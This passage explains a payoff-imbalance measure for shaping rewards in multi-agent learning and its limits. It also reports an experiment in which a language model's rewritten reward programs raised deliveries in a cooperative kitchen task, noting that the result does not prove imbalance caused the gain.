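Here Sᵢ is the total discounted shaping reward of agent i. If two agents have totals of 6 and 2, Δ = 4/8 = 0.5. When all the totals are positive, Δ is the Gini index multiplied by n/(n − 1), so it reaches 1 when one agent receives everything.

In a kitchen where the agents had to pass ingredients to each other, payoff imbalance fell substantially over two rounds of rewriting the programs, and deliveries rose from 1.60 to 5.15 per episode. Urgun and Gungor suggest that the later programs gave useful guidance to both agents instead of mainly to one. The language model received the imbalance scores as feedback, but programs were selected only for task performance. The experiment therefore does not show that lower imbalance caused the rise in deliveries.

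The measure also doesn't account for how much work each agent does. If one agent carries every ingredient but both receive equal shaping rewards, Δ is 0. The absolute size of the shaping rewards also has almost no effect on Δ. If one agent receives 0.1 and the other receives nothing, Δ is close to 1, even though 0.1 is small compared with the shared reward of 20 for a delivery.
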